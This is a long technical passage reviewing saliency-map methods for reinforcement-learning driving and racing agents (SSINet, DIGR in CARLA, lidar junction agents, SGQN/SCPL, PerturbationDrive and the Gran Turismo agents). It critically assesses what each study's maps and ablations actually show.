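Shi and colleagues also used SSINet to investigate why some agents drove better than others. They compared agents trained with PPO, SAC and TD3 on the same network, and then PPO agents with five networks: U-Net, DeepLab-v3, FC-DenseNet and two versions of RefineNet. Yang and colleagues later chose a simple U-Net for their masks because complex networks may highlight things irrelevant to the task.

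Differences between these masks are hard to attribute to the agents, because the decoder works from the agent's own encoder. Changing the agent's network therefore also changes the tool that draws the mask, and this can have a large effect. When Zuo and colleagues explained one Super Mario agent with three masking networks, the mask's sparseness, which is higher when a few pixels hold most of the mask's total, was 62.3 percent with DeepLab-v3 and 19.8 percent with U-Net. Comparing algorithms on one network avoids most of this problem, but $\lambda$ still affects the comparison, because an agent that reacts less strongly to everything it sees will get a smaller mask at the same $\lambda$.

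To test how agents cope with unfamiliar scenes, Shi and colleagues ran an agent trained on a simple loop on that map and nine others, which added corners, U-turns, S-turns and zigzags. They attributed failures to the agent's attention shifting from the road to irrelevant parts of the scene. Yang and colleagues give an example from their own masks, where the highlight moved onto the grass in a zigzag turn that the agent had never met in training, and the agent failed.

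This explanation is plausible, but the unfamiliar turn is as new to the masking network as to the agent. If the decoder learned only from frames of the simple loop, it may draw a poor mask in a zigzag even when the agent is still following the lines. One can check this by running the agent on the masked frame. If its steering no longer matches its steering on the full frame, the mask is poor. The bright grass may also be a result of the car leaving its course rather than the cause, since a car that has already turned too late has mostly grass in front of it. Replacing the grass with another texture just before the turn would show whether it affects the steering.

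## CARLA: faster maps, and maps used to train and test drivers

SSINet avoids slow blurring by training a second network to draw the map. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2023) instead retrained the driver so that a quick gradient-based map of the new driver looks like a slow blur map of the old one. They call the method distillation with selective input gradient regularization (DIGR). Their paper, *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation*, is the journal version of a 2022 preprint, *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, and adds further tests on Breakout.

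Their agent drives in CARLA, an open-source simulator with realistic towns, highways, traffic and weather. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, examined around 100 papers that use CARLA for reinforcement learning. More than 80 percent rely on model-free methods, which learn to act without learning to predict how the traffic will respond. These agents make no explicit traffic forecasts that a person could inspect, which is one reason to look for explanations in the images they receive.

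### The cost of a blur map at highway speed

The car's camera produces a 128-by-128 colour image every 0.05 seconds. One blur map took 0.97 seconds on a graphics card, because the network has to process a blurred copy of the image for every point scored. In that time the camera produces 19 more images, and a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 27 metres. A plain gradient map took only 0.0021 seconds, but the trained driver's gradient maps were of little use because they were noisy and were bright in the middle of the image whatever the traffic was doing.

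The delay matters little to an engineer investigating a crash, who can store the images and compute the maps overnight. But a safety driver, or a program that monitors the car and can stop it, needs the maps while the car is moving. A coarser grid would shorten the delay without any retraining, but maps would have to be computed about twenty times faster to keep up with the camera, and a grid with a twentieth of the points would make it hard to tell one car from the next.

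### How DIGR retrains the driver

The method has four steps:

1. Train a driver with PPO. In CARLA, this driver practised for a million steps on a highway, where it had to avoid collisions.
2. Store 2,500 images that this driver meets and compute a blur map for each. At 0.97 seconds per map, this takes about 40 minutes.
3. Give a new network random weights and train it to match the old driver's action probabilities. This kind of copying is policy distillation, and the old driver is the teacher.
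4. During the same training, penalise the new network's gradients wherever the teacher's blur map is dark.

The blur score of pixel $i$ compares the teacher's action probabilities $\pi_T$ on the image $s$ with those on $s^{(i)}$, the same image blurred around that pixel. The gradient score uses the new driver's probabilities $\pi_\theta$:

$$f_i=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(s)\,\|\,\pi_T(s^{(i)})\big),\qquad g_i=\Big|\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\partial\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\partial s_i}\Big|$$

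Dividing each score by the largest one in the image gives two maps with values between 0 and 1: $P_i$, the teacher's blur map, and $G_i$, the new driver's gradient map. The loss is

$$L=\mathbb E_{s\sim D}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[P_i\le\lambda]\,G_i\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\big)\Big]$$

The first part sums the gradient map over all pixels whose blur score is at most the threshold $\lambda = 0.1$. $D$ is the set of stored images and $N$ is the number of pixels. The second part, with weight $\alpha = 0.01$, trains the new driver to copy the teacher on images from the new driver's own trips, so it also learns what the teacher would do in situations the teacher would have avoided.

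The 0.1 threshold is stricter than it looks because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the action probabilities. If a car shifts the probabilities a quarter as much as the most influential region does, it scores only about 0.06, and training treats it like empty road. The same car might score above 0.1 if nothing more influential were in view.

The gradient score can also miss pixels that affect the driver's choice of action. The sum inside it is half the derivative of $\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^2$, which is high when the policy strongly favours one action. The score therefore measures how a pixel affects the driver's confidence. Suppose the driver gives steering left and steering right a probability of 0.45 each, and braking 0.1. A pixel that moves probability from left to right scores zero because the two terms cancel, while a pixel that moves probability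 from left to braking gets a nonzero score. The map could therefore be dark over an object that determines whether the car steers left or right.

The paper never lists the car's actions, but the gradient score sums over discrete actions, each with its own probability. The driver therefore presumably chose from a list, as the rally agent did, rather than outputting a steering angle. For a continuous policy, both KL terms would still work, using the formula for Gaussians, but the gradient score would need a replacement, such as the derivative of the mean steering angle.

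### What the maps and the attacks showed

In the four main CARLA examples, the new driver's gradient maps look much like the teacher's blur maps. Both are bright over nearby vehicles, and in one example also over the kerb. Neither is bright over the agent's own car, which always appears in the same place in the image. Xing and colleagues reason that an object that never moves in the image doesn't affect performance. The lack of brightness there is also slight evidence in favour of blur saliency, because a method that merely responded to contrast would have highlighted the car's sharp edges.

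The new driver performed about as well as the teacher, according to the paper's learning curve. The paper describes the teacher as driving smoothly and steering to avoid other vehicles but gives no collision rate, so it is hard to judge how good either driver is.

Xing and colleagues also tested the drivers against four kinds of adversarial attack, which use the network's derivatives to find a tiny change to the pixels that alters the action as much as possible. Over 20 runs in CARLA, the DIGR driver withstood all four much better than the teacher did. A network trained to copy the teacher without the gradient penalty was only slightly more robust than the teacher, so most of the gain came from the penalty.

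The attacks exploited the same kind of sensitivity that the teacher's noisy gradient maps display, so at least part of the apparent noise was a real weakness of the teacher. A person who saw only its clean blur maps would have missed this weakness. The gain in robustness may be smaller than it seems, though, because all four attacks rely on derivatives, and very flat derivatives can make such attacks fail even when a network isn't safe. Trying many small random changes would show whether the DIGR driver is robust to attacks that don't use its gradients.

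For a numerical comparison, Xing and colleagues used a small grid world in which a red agent must fetch a green object and ignore a blue and a yellow one. They assumed that the agent and the target matter and empty tiles do not, and they left out the walls and the other two objects because their role was uncertain. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so 0.5 would be chance.

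| Map | Average saliency on agent and target | Average saliency on empty tiles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, plain gradient | 56.0 | 278.1 | 0.840 |
| Teacher, guided backpropagation | 82.8 | 35.7 | 0.993 |
| Teacher, blur map | 86.1 | 77.8 | 0.989 |
| DIGR agent, plain gradient | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.997 |

DIGR has the best score, but guided backpropagation comes close without any retraining. It also beats the blur maps that DIGR learns from and needs only one backward pass, so a quick, clean map was already available, at least in this simple task. Guided backpropagation failed the weight check by Adebayo and colleagues, which is a reason to distrust it. But the table doesn't show whether DIGR or guided backpropagation is more faithful, because the scores measure agreement with what a person expects.

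### Which driver the map explains

The clean map comes from the new driver, which was trained to make its map resemble the teacher's blur map. The resemblance therefore shows that the training worked, but adds no independent evidence that the teacher relied on nearby vehicles. The two drivers' similar behavior doesn't provide such evidence either, because networks can choose the same actions for different reasons. For example, Greydanus and colleagues' agents with hint pixels looked the same in play as the control agents, although they relied on different parts of the screen.

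This objection is much weaker if the new driver replaces the teacher in the car, because the map then describes the network that is driving. But a dark region on that map may still affect its driving. The penalty encourages a flat response to small changes, but the driver could still respond strongly to large ones. The penalty also applies to scores relative to the brightest pixel, so training can reduce it by making the driver more sensitive to one car instead of less sensitive to everything else. Blur maps of the new driver would show whether the regions that are dark on its gradient maps have little effect.

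The journal version adds tests that suggest how far the penalty shapes the map. In Breakout, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.7 changed the maps little. At 0.9, the penalty covered the whole paddle, and the paddle became fainter on the map, although an agent can hardly play well without knowing where its paddle is. Xing and colleagues suggest that copying the teacher restores some of the gradients that the penalty removes. If so, the map is a compromise between the two parts of the loss, and its brightness depends partly on a manually chosen setting.

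They also point out that expert annotations could replace the blur maps. An engineer could then decide in advance what the map should highlight. A control experiment could therefore train a driver with deliberately wrong maps, such as ones that are bright over the trees. If that driver performs just as well and its own map is bright over the trees, a clean map over the traffic would be weak evidence of what a driver needs to see.

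### A lidar agent at a junction

In *Carl-Lead*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a Jacobian map, which takes one backward pass, without retraining the agent. Their CARLA agent crosses junctions that have no traffic lights. Software draws points from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, onto a road map covering 70 by 50 metres around the car. The agent receives three of these images, which together span one second. It chooses only a target speed of 0, 10, 20 or 30 kilometres per hour, and a separate algorithm steers. On left turns at a T-junction in regular traffic, the agent succeeded in 93 percent of 200 trials, compared with 88.5 percent for a carefully tuned rule-based driver.

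The agent is a dueling network, like the Atari agents of Wang and colleagues, and the map is the derivative of its highest $Q$ value. Cai and colleagues show maps from three moments of one left turn. In the first two, the agent was braking or moving forward slowly, and the bright areas were around the other vehicles. In the third, it was accelerating out of the junction, and the bright areas were scattered along its route. Cai and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to attend to its surroundings in a reasonable way.

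The maps fit that conclusion but don't test it. A collision is penalized 50 points, while a step at full speed earns 1, so a nearby vehicle should affect the predicted reward for every speed. It could therefore be bright on the map without affecting which speed the agent chooses. A map of the advantage, which the network already computes, would have avoided this problem.

The drawn images would also make it unusually easy to intervene, for example by erasing a vehicle's points from all three images and seeing whether the agent picks a higher speed. The edited images would look like ordinary pictures of an emptier junction, except in the area that the vehicle had hidden from the scanner. Cai and colleagues suspect that the agent infers other vehicles' speeds from the sequence of images. One could test this by replacing the two older images with copies of the newest, which would make all traffic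 appear to stand still.

### Maps as a training signal

Some researchers use saliency maps to change what an agent relies on. SGQN (saliency-guided Q-networks), the method of Bertoin and colleagues, adds a masking term and a map-prediction term to the training of a SAC agent. The masking term is

$$L_C=\mathbb E\big[(Q(s,a)-Q(s\odot M,a))^2\big]$$

The mask $M$, made with guided backpropagation, is 1 for the highest-scored pixels and 0 for the rest. The prediction term uses altered images, such as blends with unrelated photographs.

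The two terms seem to reinforce each other. In the hardest test, which replaced the background, the ground and the shadows in five simulated control tasks, plain SAC scored 126 on average. Adding only the first term raised the average to 362, only the second to 375, and both to 747. Bertoin and colleagues explain that the first term sharpens the maps, which gives the second term better targets, and the features learned from those targets improve the maps in turn.

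The same loop could reinforce a mistake if the early maps highlight something irrelevant. The maps may also contribute little to the gain in score, since any mask that keeps the robot and removes the scenery might be enough, and an edge detector could produce a similar mask on a plain background. Training one group of agents with edge-detector masks would show how much the maps contribute.

In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested SGQN and their extension of it, SCPL, on driving. SCPL applies the masking term to altered images as well as originals. It also trains the agent to choose similar actions for both and to predict the next step and its reward. The agents learned to drive on a CARLA highway at noon in clear weather, then drove in five other kinds of weather without further training.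 The table shows the average distance they drove without a collision in at most 1,000 time steps. SVEA trains the critic on altered images without using saliency maps.

| Weather | SAC | SVEA | SGQN | SCPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon (training) | 472 | 297 | 614 | 643 |
| Wet noon | 468 | 353 | 473 | 564 |
| Hard rain, noon | 306 | 268 | 406 | 442 |
| Wet sunset | 23 | 125 | 39 | 271 |
| Soft rain, sunset | 45 | 22 | 59 | 243 |
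| Medium rain, sunset | 44 | 42 | 63 | 242 |
| Average of the five tests | 177 | 162 | 208 | 352 |

SCPL drove 69 percent farther than SGQN in the tests, and nearly all of that lead came from the sunset scenes. At noon, the two differed by less than the variation between runs. SGQN did little better than plain SAC at sunset, so its large gains on tasks with a changed background did not carry over to a change in the light. Even SCPL covered only about 40 percent of its training distance at sunset.

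It is unclear how much of SCPL's advantage comes from the maps, because Sun and colleagues report results for its separate parts on the five control tasks but not in CARLA. In the hardest test on those tasks, SCPL with only the altered training images and the masking terms scored 733, while SVEA, which uses altered images without masks, scored 467. Adding the term for similar actions raised SCPL's score to 819, and adding the predictions raised it to 853. The masks therefore probably helped in those tasks, but SVEA differs in other details too, and the relative importance of SCPL's parts may be different for a car driving into low sun.

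### Maps used to search for failures

A saliency map needs an existing image, so it can't reveal a danger that nobody has recorded. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generated new images instead. They trained a network to compress frames into 100 pairs of numbers and reconstruct them, then searched over those numbers for images that would produce extreme outputs from the agent, such as a low predicted value for even its best action.

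Saliency maps help with the reconstruction. A network of this kind tends to lose small objects such as the ball in Pong, because a few wrong pixels hardly affect the average error. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore weight the error at each pixel by its share of the total saliency, computed with guided backpropagation:

$$L_p=\sum_i w_i(\hat s_i-s_i)^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{|\nabla\pi(s)_i|}{\sum_j|\nabla\pi(s)_j|}$$

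Here $\hat s$ is the reconstructed frame. They tested this by letting agents play from reconstructed frames. A Pong agent that scored 14 with real frames scored −8 with ordinary reconstructions and 4 with saliency-weighted ones. The score returned to 14 when the training also required the agent's outputs to stay the same. This is practical evidence that the maps pick out pixels the Pong agent needs. In Q*bert the weights made almost no difference, raising the score from 26 to 28, compared with 64 with real frames.

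They also applied the method to an agent that learned to drive in their own simulator, among pedestrians who crossed only when no car was coming or at traffic lights. Its input was a sequence of four images whose colours marked the type of object, such as road, car or person. The generated images with the lowest predicted values contained traffic lights and other cars, but none showed the agent's car about to hit a person. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that the agent had not learned that hitting people is bad. They moved it to a version of the simulator in which pedestrians crossed while looking at their phones, and it ran them over.

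The second step makes this case convincing, because the generated images alone are weak evidence. The generator learned from frames in which nobody stepped in front of a car, so it may have been unable to draw such a scene, regardless of how the agent would have rated it. The driving test confirms that the agent is dangerous, but the paper gives no collision rate. Even a careful driver would hit some people who walk into the road without looking. Comparing the agent with one trained among distracted pedestrians would show how many collisions were avoidable.

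*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) uses saliency to choose which parts of an image to alter. The testing tool sits between a simulator and a driving network and can apply 38 kinds of still-image change, including noise, blur and fog, as well as moving rain and snow. In one mode, it computes a Grad-CAM map and alters only the brightest regions. It can also place raindrops on the bright regions and let them slide out of view. The simulation runs at 30 frames per second, which leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. The tool can therefore recompute the map only occasionally and reuse the same mask in between, so the mask may lag behind a car it was meant to cover.

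Leonhard and colleagues ran 2,450 simulated drives to rank the changes by how badly they disturbed DAVE-2, a lane-keeping network from the group behind PilotNet. DAVE-2 learned by imitation, not reinforcement, and the paper reports no separate results for changes aimed at salient regions. The tool can also alter the map's darkest regions or the same number of random pixels, so it could be used to check whether damage to the bright regions pushes the car farther from the middle of its lane than equal damage elsewhere. That would test the map over a whole drive and not just on a single output. For a fair comparison, the random regions should have the same shape as the salient ones, since scattered pixels hide much less of an object than a solid patch does.

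The placement of the tool's masks would limit such a test. Leonhard and colleagues concentrate them on the road and other road users because they consider the background usually irrelevant to driving. A network that steers by the skyline, as the Enduro agent may have done with its mountains, could then seem robust because the tool never altered the part of the image it relied on.

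## Gran Turismo: maps of super-human racing agents

Two agents match or beat the best human players in Gran Turismo 7, a PlayStation racing simulator. Their saliency maps are often bright over tree lines and the horizon, whereas PerturbationDrive's masks mostly leave out the background. Vasco, Seno and colleagues trained the first agent, which drives alone against the clock, and described it in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024). A year later, some of the same researchers published a second agent, which races against 19 other cars.

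### A driver with a 64-pixel view

The first agent's actor receives a 64-by-64 colour image and 17 numbers from the car ten times a second. The image is the simulator's camera view, which shows the road ahead and a rear-view mirror at the top. It is scaled down from 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so each pixel replaces a block 30 pixels wide and about 17 high. The 17 numbers describe the car's velocity, acceleration and rotation, its current controls and its recent steering. The actor outputs a combined value for throttle and brake, and a change in the steering angle of at most 3 degrees.

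During training, the critic receives the coordinates of the track's edges and centre line over the next six seconds of driving instead of an image. These coordinates help it predict the return even when a bend hides the road. Vasco and colleagues trained both networks with QR-SAC, a version of soft actor-critic whose critic predicts a range of possible returns rather than just the average. The agent earns reward for progress along the track and loses it for leaving the track, hitting walls or steering jerkily.

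After training, the actor drives without the critic. On each track, the fastest agent from each of five training runs drove 100 laps. The table compares these laps with the fastest human lap in an online event that used the same car.

| Track | Human players | Agent's laps that beat the fastest human lap |
|---|---|---|
| Monza | 138,306 | 94.0% |
| Tokyo Expressway | 131,598 | 99.8% |
| Spa-Francorchamps | 144,308 | 100% |

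Agents trained without the image could not drive, and no agent could drive when its other readings contained more than 6 percent noise. A saliency map of the image therefore covers only part of what determines each action.

The critic never receives the image, so it can't have an image map like the one that drew attention to the tunnel in Breakout. One could instead differentiate the predicted return with respect to the track coordinates to see how much of the road ahead affects it. Vasco and colleagues approached that question by retraining the agents. Limiting the coordinates to the next 2 seconds made the agents unreliable, while 4 seconds worked slightly better than 6.

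### Turning Guided Grad-CAM into a steering map

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a coarse Grad-CAM map by a finer map from guided backpropagation. For a classifier, it explains the score of one label. Vasco and colleagues used it to explain the mean steering action $a$, in seven steps:

1. Run the actor on an image and the car's readings, and take the mean $a$ of the steering distribution.
2. Compute the derivative of $a$ with respect to the 512 feature maps in the last convolutional layer.
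3. Average the derivatives over each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative values to zero. This is the Grad-CAM map.
5. In a separate backward pass, compute the derivative of $a$ with respect to the pixels of the image, and remove negative values.
6. Multiply the two maps. (The Grad-CAM map has to be enlarged to the size of the image first.)
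7. Rescale the result and, if desired, remove scores below a threshold.

This agent's last convolutional layer is only a 4-by-4 grid, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels, or 480 by 270 pixels of the original image. But each cell can react to anything in a square 46 pixels wide, because it sits after four layers of 4-pixel filters that each halve the resolution. For the four middle cells, that square covers about half of the image. The Grad-CAM part can therefore barely separate a kerb from the trees behind it, and nearly all the fine detail in the final map comes from step 5.

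Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when they randomized a classifier's weights. Guided backpropagation removes negative signals at every ReLU, but step 5 mentions removing them only from the final derivative. If the researchers did only that, their map is closer to a plain gradient, which passed Adebayo and colleagues' test. Randomizing the racing agent's weights would show directly how much its maps depend on what it learned.

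Steps 4 and 5 keep only positive values, which favours evidence for steering in one direction. This suits a classifier, but for steering, a negative value is as meaningful as a positive one. Suppose positive means left, and the right kerb pushes the steering 0.5 degrees left while the left kerb pushes it 0.5 degrees right. The two kerbs matter equally and their effects cancel, so the car drives straight, but the map highlights only the right kerb.

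For classifiers, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the derivatives to make a second map, which shows the regions that lower the score. For a steering agent, this second map would show the evidence for turning the other way.

Removing negative values from the pixel derivatives also favours bright features over dark ones. If a dark tree makes the agent steer left, brightening the tree would weaken the effect, so the derivative at the tree is negative and the tree disappears from the map.

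The maps also explain the change in the steering angle rather than the angle itself. In the middle of a long bend, the agent may hold the wheel still, so $a$ is near zero while the car is turning hard. The map then shows what would make the agent move the wheel, not why the car is turning. Rescaling in step 7 hides the strength of the effect, so a frame in which the image hardly affects the steering can look as bright as one in which it determines it.

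### Horizons, kerbs and the mirror

On long straights, the maps were brighter over the horizon and tree line than over the nearby kerbs. In chicanes and tight bends, they were bright over the kerbs. In one chicane at Monza, the highlight moved from the inside of the first bend to the kerb on the opposite side. Vasco and colleagues conclude that at high speed the agent mainly needs to identify where the straight ends, while in a chicane it needs the kerbs as a guide for changing direction without leaving the track.

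The interpretation of the maps on straights is incomplete, because knowing where a straight ends matters mostly for deciding when to brake, and the maps explain only the steering. A map of the throttle and brake output would be more relevant, and the same seven steps would produce one. To test whether the agent steers toward distant features, one could adapt PilotNet's shift test and move only the strip with the horizon and trees a few pixels sideways. If the agent does use those features, its steering should shift in the same direction.

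Throughout the chicane, the map omits the kerbs that push the steering in the negative direction. The moving highlight may therefore show which kerb supports a positive steering change at each moment, not which kerb matters most.

Vasco and colleagues also compare the maps with studies of human drivers, who look far ahead on straights and at the inside of the bend in corners. The resemblance suggests that similar parts of the scene are useful to both the agent and human drivers. It doesn't show that the agent has anything like a gaze, because people have to point their eyes at whatever they want to see sharply, while the network receives every pixel at the same resolution.

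The most surprising highlight was over the rear-view mirror. No other car was on the track, so the mirror could show only the road and scenery behind. Vasco and colleagues suggest that the agent used this view to locate itself, since the track never changed.

The mirror could also appear bright in the saliency map because of the method itself. The mirror's frame is a sharp edge in a fixed place, and guided backpropagation can behave like an edge detector. The mirror is also near the sky and treetops in the image, so a coarse Grad-CAM cell that is bright because of the trees may make the mirror bright too.

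### What retraining without the mirror settles

To find out whether the mirror was necessary, Vasco and colleagues covered it with black pixels and trained new agents at Monza from scratch. The new agents still consistently beat the fastest human lap. The researchers concluded that attention to the mirror was an artifact of training on a track with a fixed layout.

The experiment shows that an agent can reach super-human speed without the mirror, but not whether the first agent used it. An agent that never had a mirror can learn to find its position from the trees, the kerbs and its own speed, while one that had a mirror may rely on it.

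Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) discuss this ambiguity for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. If a network performs as well after retraining without some of its input, either the original network did not use that input or the rest of the image contained the same information. Images contain a lot of redundant information. When the researchers replaced a random 90 percent of each image's pixels and retrained, accuracy fell only from 76.7 to 63.5 percent, compared with a fall to 0.5 percent without retraining.

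*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) similarly warns that a retrained network adapts to whatever information is left, so the test can underrate a map of the original network. One cause is redundancy among informative features, some of which a network may not use until it has to learn without the others.

The conclusion about the fixed layout also goes beyond what the experiment showed. Testing it would require training agents on tracks that keep changing and checking whether their saliency maps still highlight the mirror.

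Testing whether the first agent used the mirror requires changing what the mirror shows while keeping the agent's weights fixed. Pasting in the mirror view from another point on the same track would be better than covering the mirror with black, which is simpler but might make the agent drive badly just because it never saw a black bar in training. If the agent uses the mirror to locate itself, a view from 100 metres further on should make it brake or turn early. Swapping a piece of sky of the same size would show how much any such edit disturbs the agent.

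The retrained agents offer a further check, because they see a black bar in place of the mirror, and the bar has edges but no information about position. If their maps also highlight the bar, the original highlight on the mirror is poor evidence that the agent used the mirror to locate itself.

### Blacking out the highlighted pixels

Vasco and colleagues also tested the maps more directly, without retraining. They blacked out some of the pixels at every step for five agents trained at Monza and measured how far around the track the agents got. With up to 10 percent of the pixels (about 410 of 4,096) blacked out at random, the agents consistently completed laps, but at 20 percent they completed none. When the researchers instead blacked out the pixels that Guided Grad-CAM highlighted, on average at most 5 percent of the image, performance dropped sharply. They concluded that the highlighted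 pixels are vital for controlling the car.

This test is the paper's best evidence for the maps, and it measures the effect on driving rather than on one output. But random pixels are a weak baseline. They are scattered, so blacking them out leaves most of a kerb visible, whereas the highlighted pixels probably form clusters that can hide a whole section of it. Random pixels also change position from step to step, while the highlighted ones tend to follow the same object.

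The one-directional map makes the comparison even less fair. Blacking out pixels that push the steering left should push it right at every step. If each error is 0.3 degrees, ten errors in the same direction add up to 3 degrees within a second, while ten in random directions typically add up to only about 1 degree. The agent observes its steering angle and can correct some of this, but a steady error is still harder to correct than random ones.

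A fairer control would match the number of black pixels, the size and shape of the clusters, how long they stay in place, and their contrast with the surroundings. Flipping each map left to right would preserve most of these properties but cover the wrong places. Another control would be the strongest pixels from an edge detector, which Hooker and colleagues used as a baseline because it does not depend on the network. If hiding those pixels did as much damage as hiding the pixels the maps highlight, the maps would add little to what the image alone provides.

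An even stricter test would check the direction of the error, which a map that merely marks conspicuous objects would not predict. Blacking out the pixels on the positive map should make the car drift to one side, and blacking out those on the reversed map should make it drift to the other.

The choice of black also matters, because black pixels on a bright sky just above the tree line may look like more trees. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on image classifiers with different replacements for the removed pixels, such as black, an average colour and noise. The ranking of more than 15 saliency methods depended heavily on the replacement. They also found that replacements that were better at removing information produced images less like those the network was used to. The racing agents seem especially vulnerable to unfamiliar images, since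 they couldn't complete a lap at a different time of day from the one in training. Repeating the test with a blur or colours from neighbouring pixels would show how much of the damage comes from the black.

### Racing 19 opponents

In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) trained the second agent to overtake. It starts last in a field of 20 cars and races four laps against the game's built-in drivers. Its critic receives the positions and movements of nearby opponents as well as the track coordinates. The actor again receives only an image and the car's own readings, but it also has a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent layer that carries 512 numbers from one step to the next.

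The researchers compared the agent with a former world champion of the game, another expert player, and GT Sophy, an earlier Sony agent that receives track and opponent data while driving. On the Tokyo track, the new agent won by larger margins than all three. At Spa, it matched GT Sophy and beat both people. At Le Mans, it did better than most of the champion's races but spent more time in contact with other cars. The human results are much less certain because each person drove only three trials per track, while each selected version of the agent drove 500 races.

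Lee and colleagues covered the mirror, noting that the earlier experiment had shown it was not critical. But that experiment involved no other cars, and in a race the mirror can show an opponent about to overtake. The new agent's results are better evidence that a racing agent can do without the mirror, at least against the game's built-in drivers.

### Integrated gradients with a blurred baseline

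For this agent the researchers used integrated gradients, which add up derivatives at points between a baseline image and the real one. They used 20 points, and their baseline was a blurred copy of the real image in which each pixel is the average of a 7-by-7 square around it. They displayed the pixels that made up the top 90 percent of the scores. Integrated gradients score every pixel, so the maps are finer than Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

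Near other cars, the maps were bright over the cars' lower parts and shadows, which Lee and colleagues interpret as the agent estimating whether there is room to overtake. On straights, the maps were bright over the tree line, the skyline and the road's vanishing point, which the researchers take as cues for locating the agent and anticipating turns. Lane markings were bright only occasionally. The researchers suggest that the agent relies on more stable cues because the usefulness of lane markings depends on where the car is and whether opponents cover them.

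The baseline provides another explanation for these patterns. Each score includes, as a factor, the difference between a pixel and its blurred copy. Suppose a black shadow (brightness 0) meets a road (brightness 1) along a straight edge. The pixels next to the edge differ from their blurred copies by 0.43. From the fourth pixel onwards, the difference is zero, so the score is also zero, however much the agent relies on the road or the shadow there.

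*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) warns that a blurred baseline favours fine detail and may give low scores to pixels that resemble their neighbours. Shadows under cars and trees against the sky are some of the sharpest contrasts on a racetrack, so they could stand out even if the agent were no more sensitive to them than to the asphalt. Repeating the maps with a different baseline, such as random noise, would show which highlights remain.

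Twenty steps may also be too few. The scores should add up to the difference between the action for the real image and the action for the blurred one. If their sum is far from that difference, the calculation needs more steps. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* recommends this check and uses 500 steps for its own examples. Lee and colleagues do not report its result. They also don't say whether the maps explain steering or throttle, which makes the claim about overtaking harder to assess because overtaking requires both.

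To support their maps, Lee and colleagues cite the first agent's black-pixel test as evidence that highly scored pixels are crucial to performance. But that test used Guided Grad-CAM on an agent that had no memory and raced without opponents. It can't show that integrated gradients find the right pixels in a different network, just as a good result for occlusion on an Atari agent doesn't validate blur saliency. The researchers could easily have rerun the test with the new agent and maps.

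### Following an action back through earlier frames

A map of the latest frame misses whatever the agent remembers, which is one explanation for the dark ball in Pong. Lee and colleagues extended their maps to earlier frames by sending derivatives back through the recurrent layer. If $a_T$ is the action at the last step $T$, $x^{(t)}$ is the frame at an earlier step $t$, and $h_t$ is the memory after that frame, the derivative is

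$$\frac{\partial a_T}{\partial x^{(t)}}=\frac{\partial a_T}{\partial h_T}\left(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_{s-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x^{(t)}}$$

Read from right to left, the right-hand side shows how the frame changes the memory, how each memory changes the next, and how the last memory changes the action. Integrated gradients with this derivative produces one map per frame, and all the maps explain the same final action.

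Lee and colleagues show a short sequence from Spa at half-second intervals, in which parts of earlier frames contribute to the last action. They conclude that the agent uses earlier frames to infer opponents' positions and paths, including information missing from the last frame.

The product in the formula can make old frames look less important than they are. If each step preserves 90 percent of the signal, 59 percent is left after half a second and 4 percent after three seconds. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this on LSTMs with artificial data in which they knew where the signal was. When the signal was in the middle of a 100-step sequence, the network classified 98.6 percent of cases correctly, so it must have used those steps. But the overlap between its gradient map and the signal was 0.000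 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A GRU also passes its memory through gates, so it could have the same problem. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) removed the bias from an LSTM by changing how it was trained, but the resulting map describes the retrained network, as with the CARLA driver trained to have clean gradients. A dark early frame is therefore weak evidence that the racing agent has forgotten that frame. A bright early frame is more informative, provided all frames share one brightness scale.

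Even then, a bright patch over an opponent in an early frame doesn't show what the agent stored about that opponent. To test whether it stored the opponent's position, one could move the opponent to the other side of the road in the early frames, keep the last frame unchanged, and replay the sequence to recompute the memory. If the agent remembers the position, it should now leave room on the other side.

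### Removing the memory

Lee and colleagues tested the importance of memory by training agents with a smaller recurrent layer or none. For each version, they chose the best agent from three training runs and ran 500 races on the Tokyo track. Reducing the memory from 512 numbers to 128 clearly worsened the results, and the agent without memory did not overtake any opponents. They conclude that memory helps the agent keep track of opponents it can no longer see and estimate their speed and direction.

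Retraining is more conclusive for the memory than it was for the mirror. The new agents could have learned a substitute for the memory but did not, so the memory provides something that the current image and readings don't. The first agent drove super-human laps without a recurrent layer, which suggests that the second agent needs its memory for the opponents rather than the track, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

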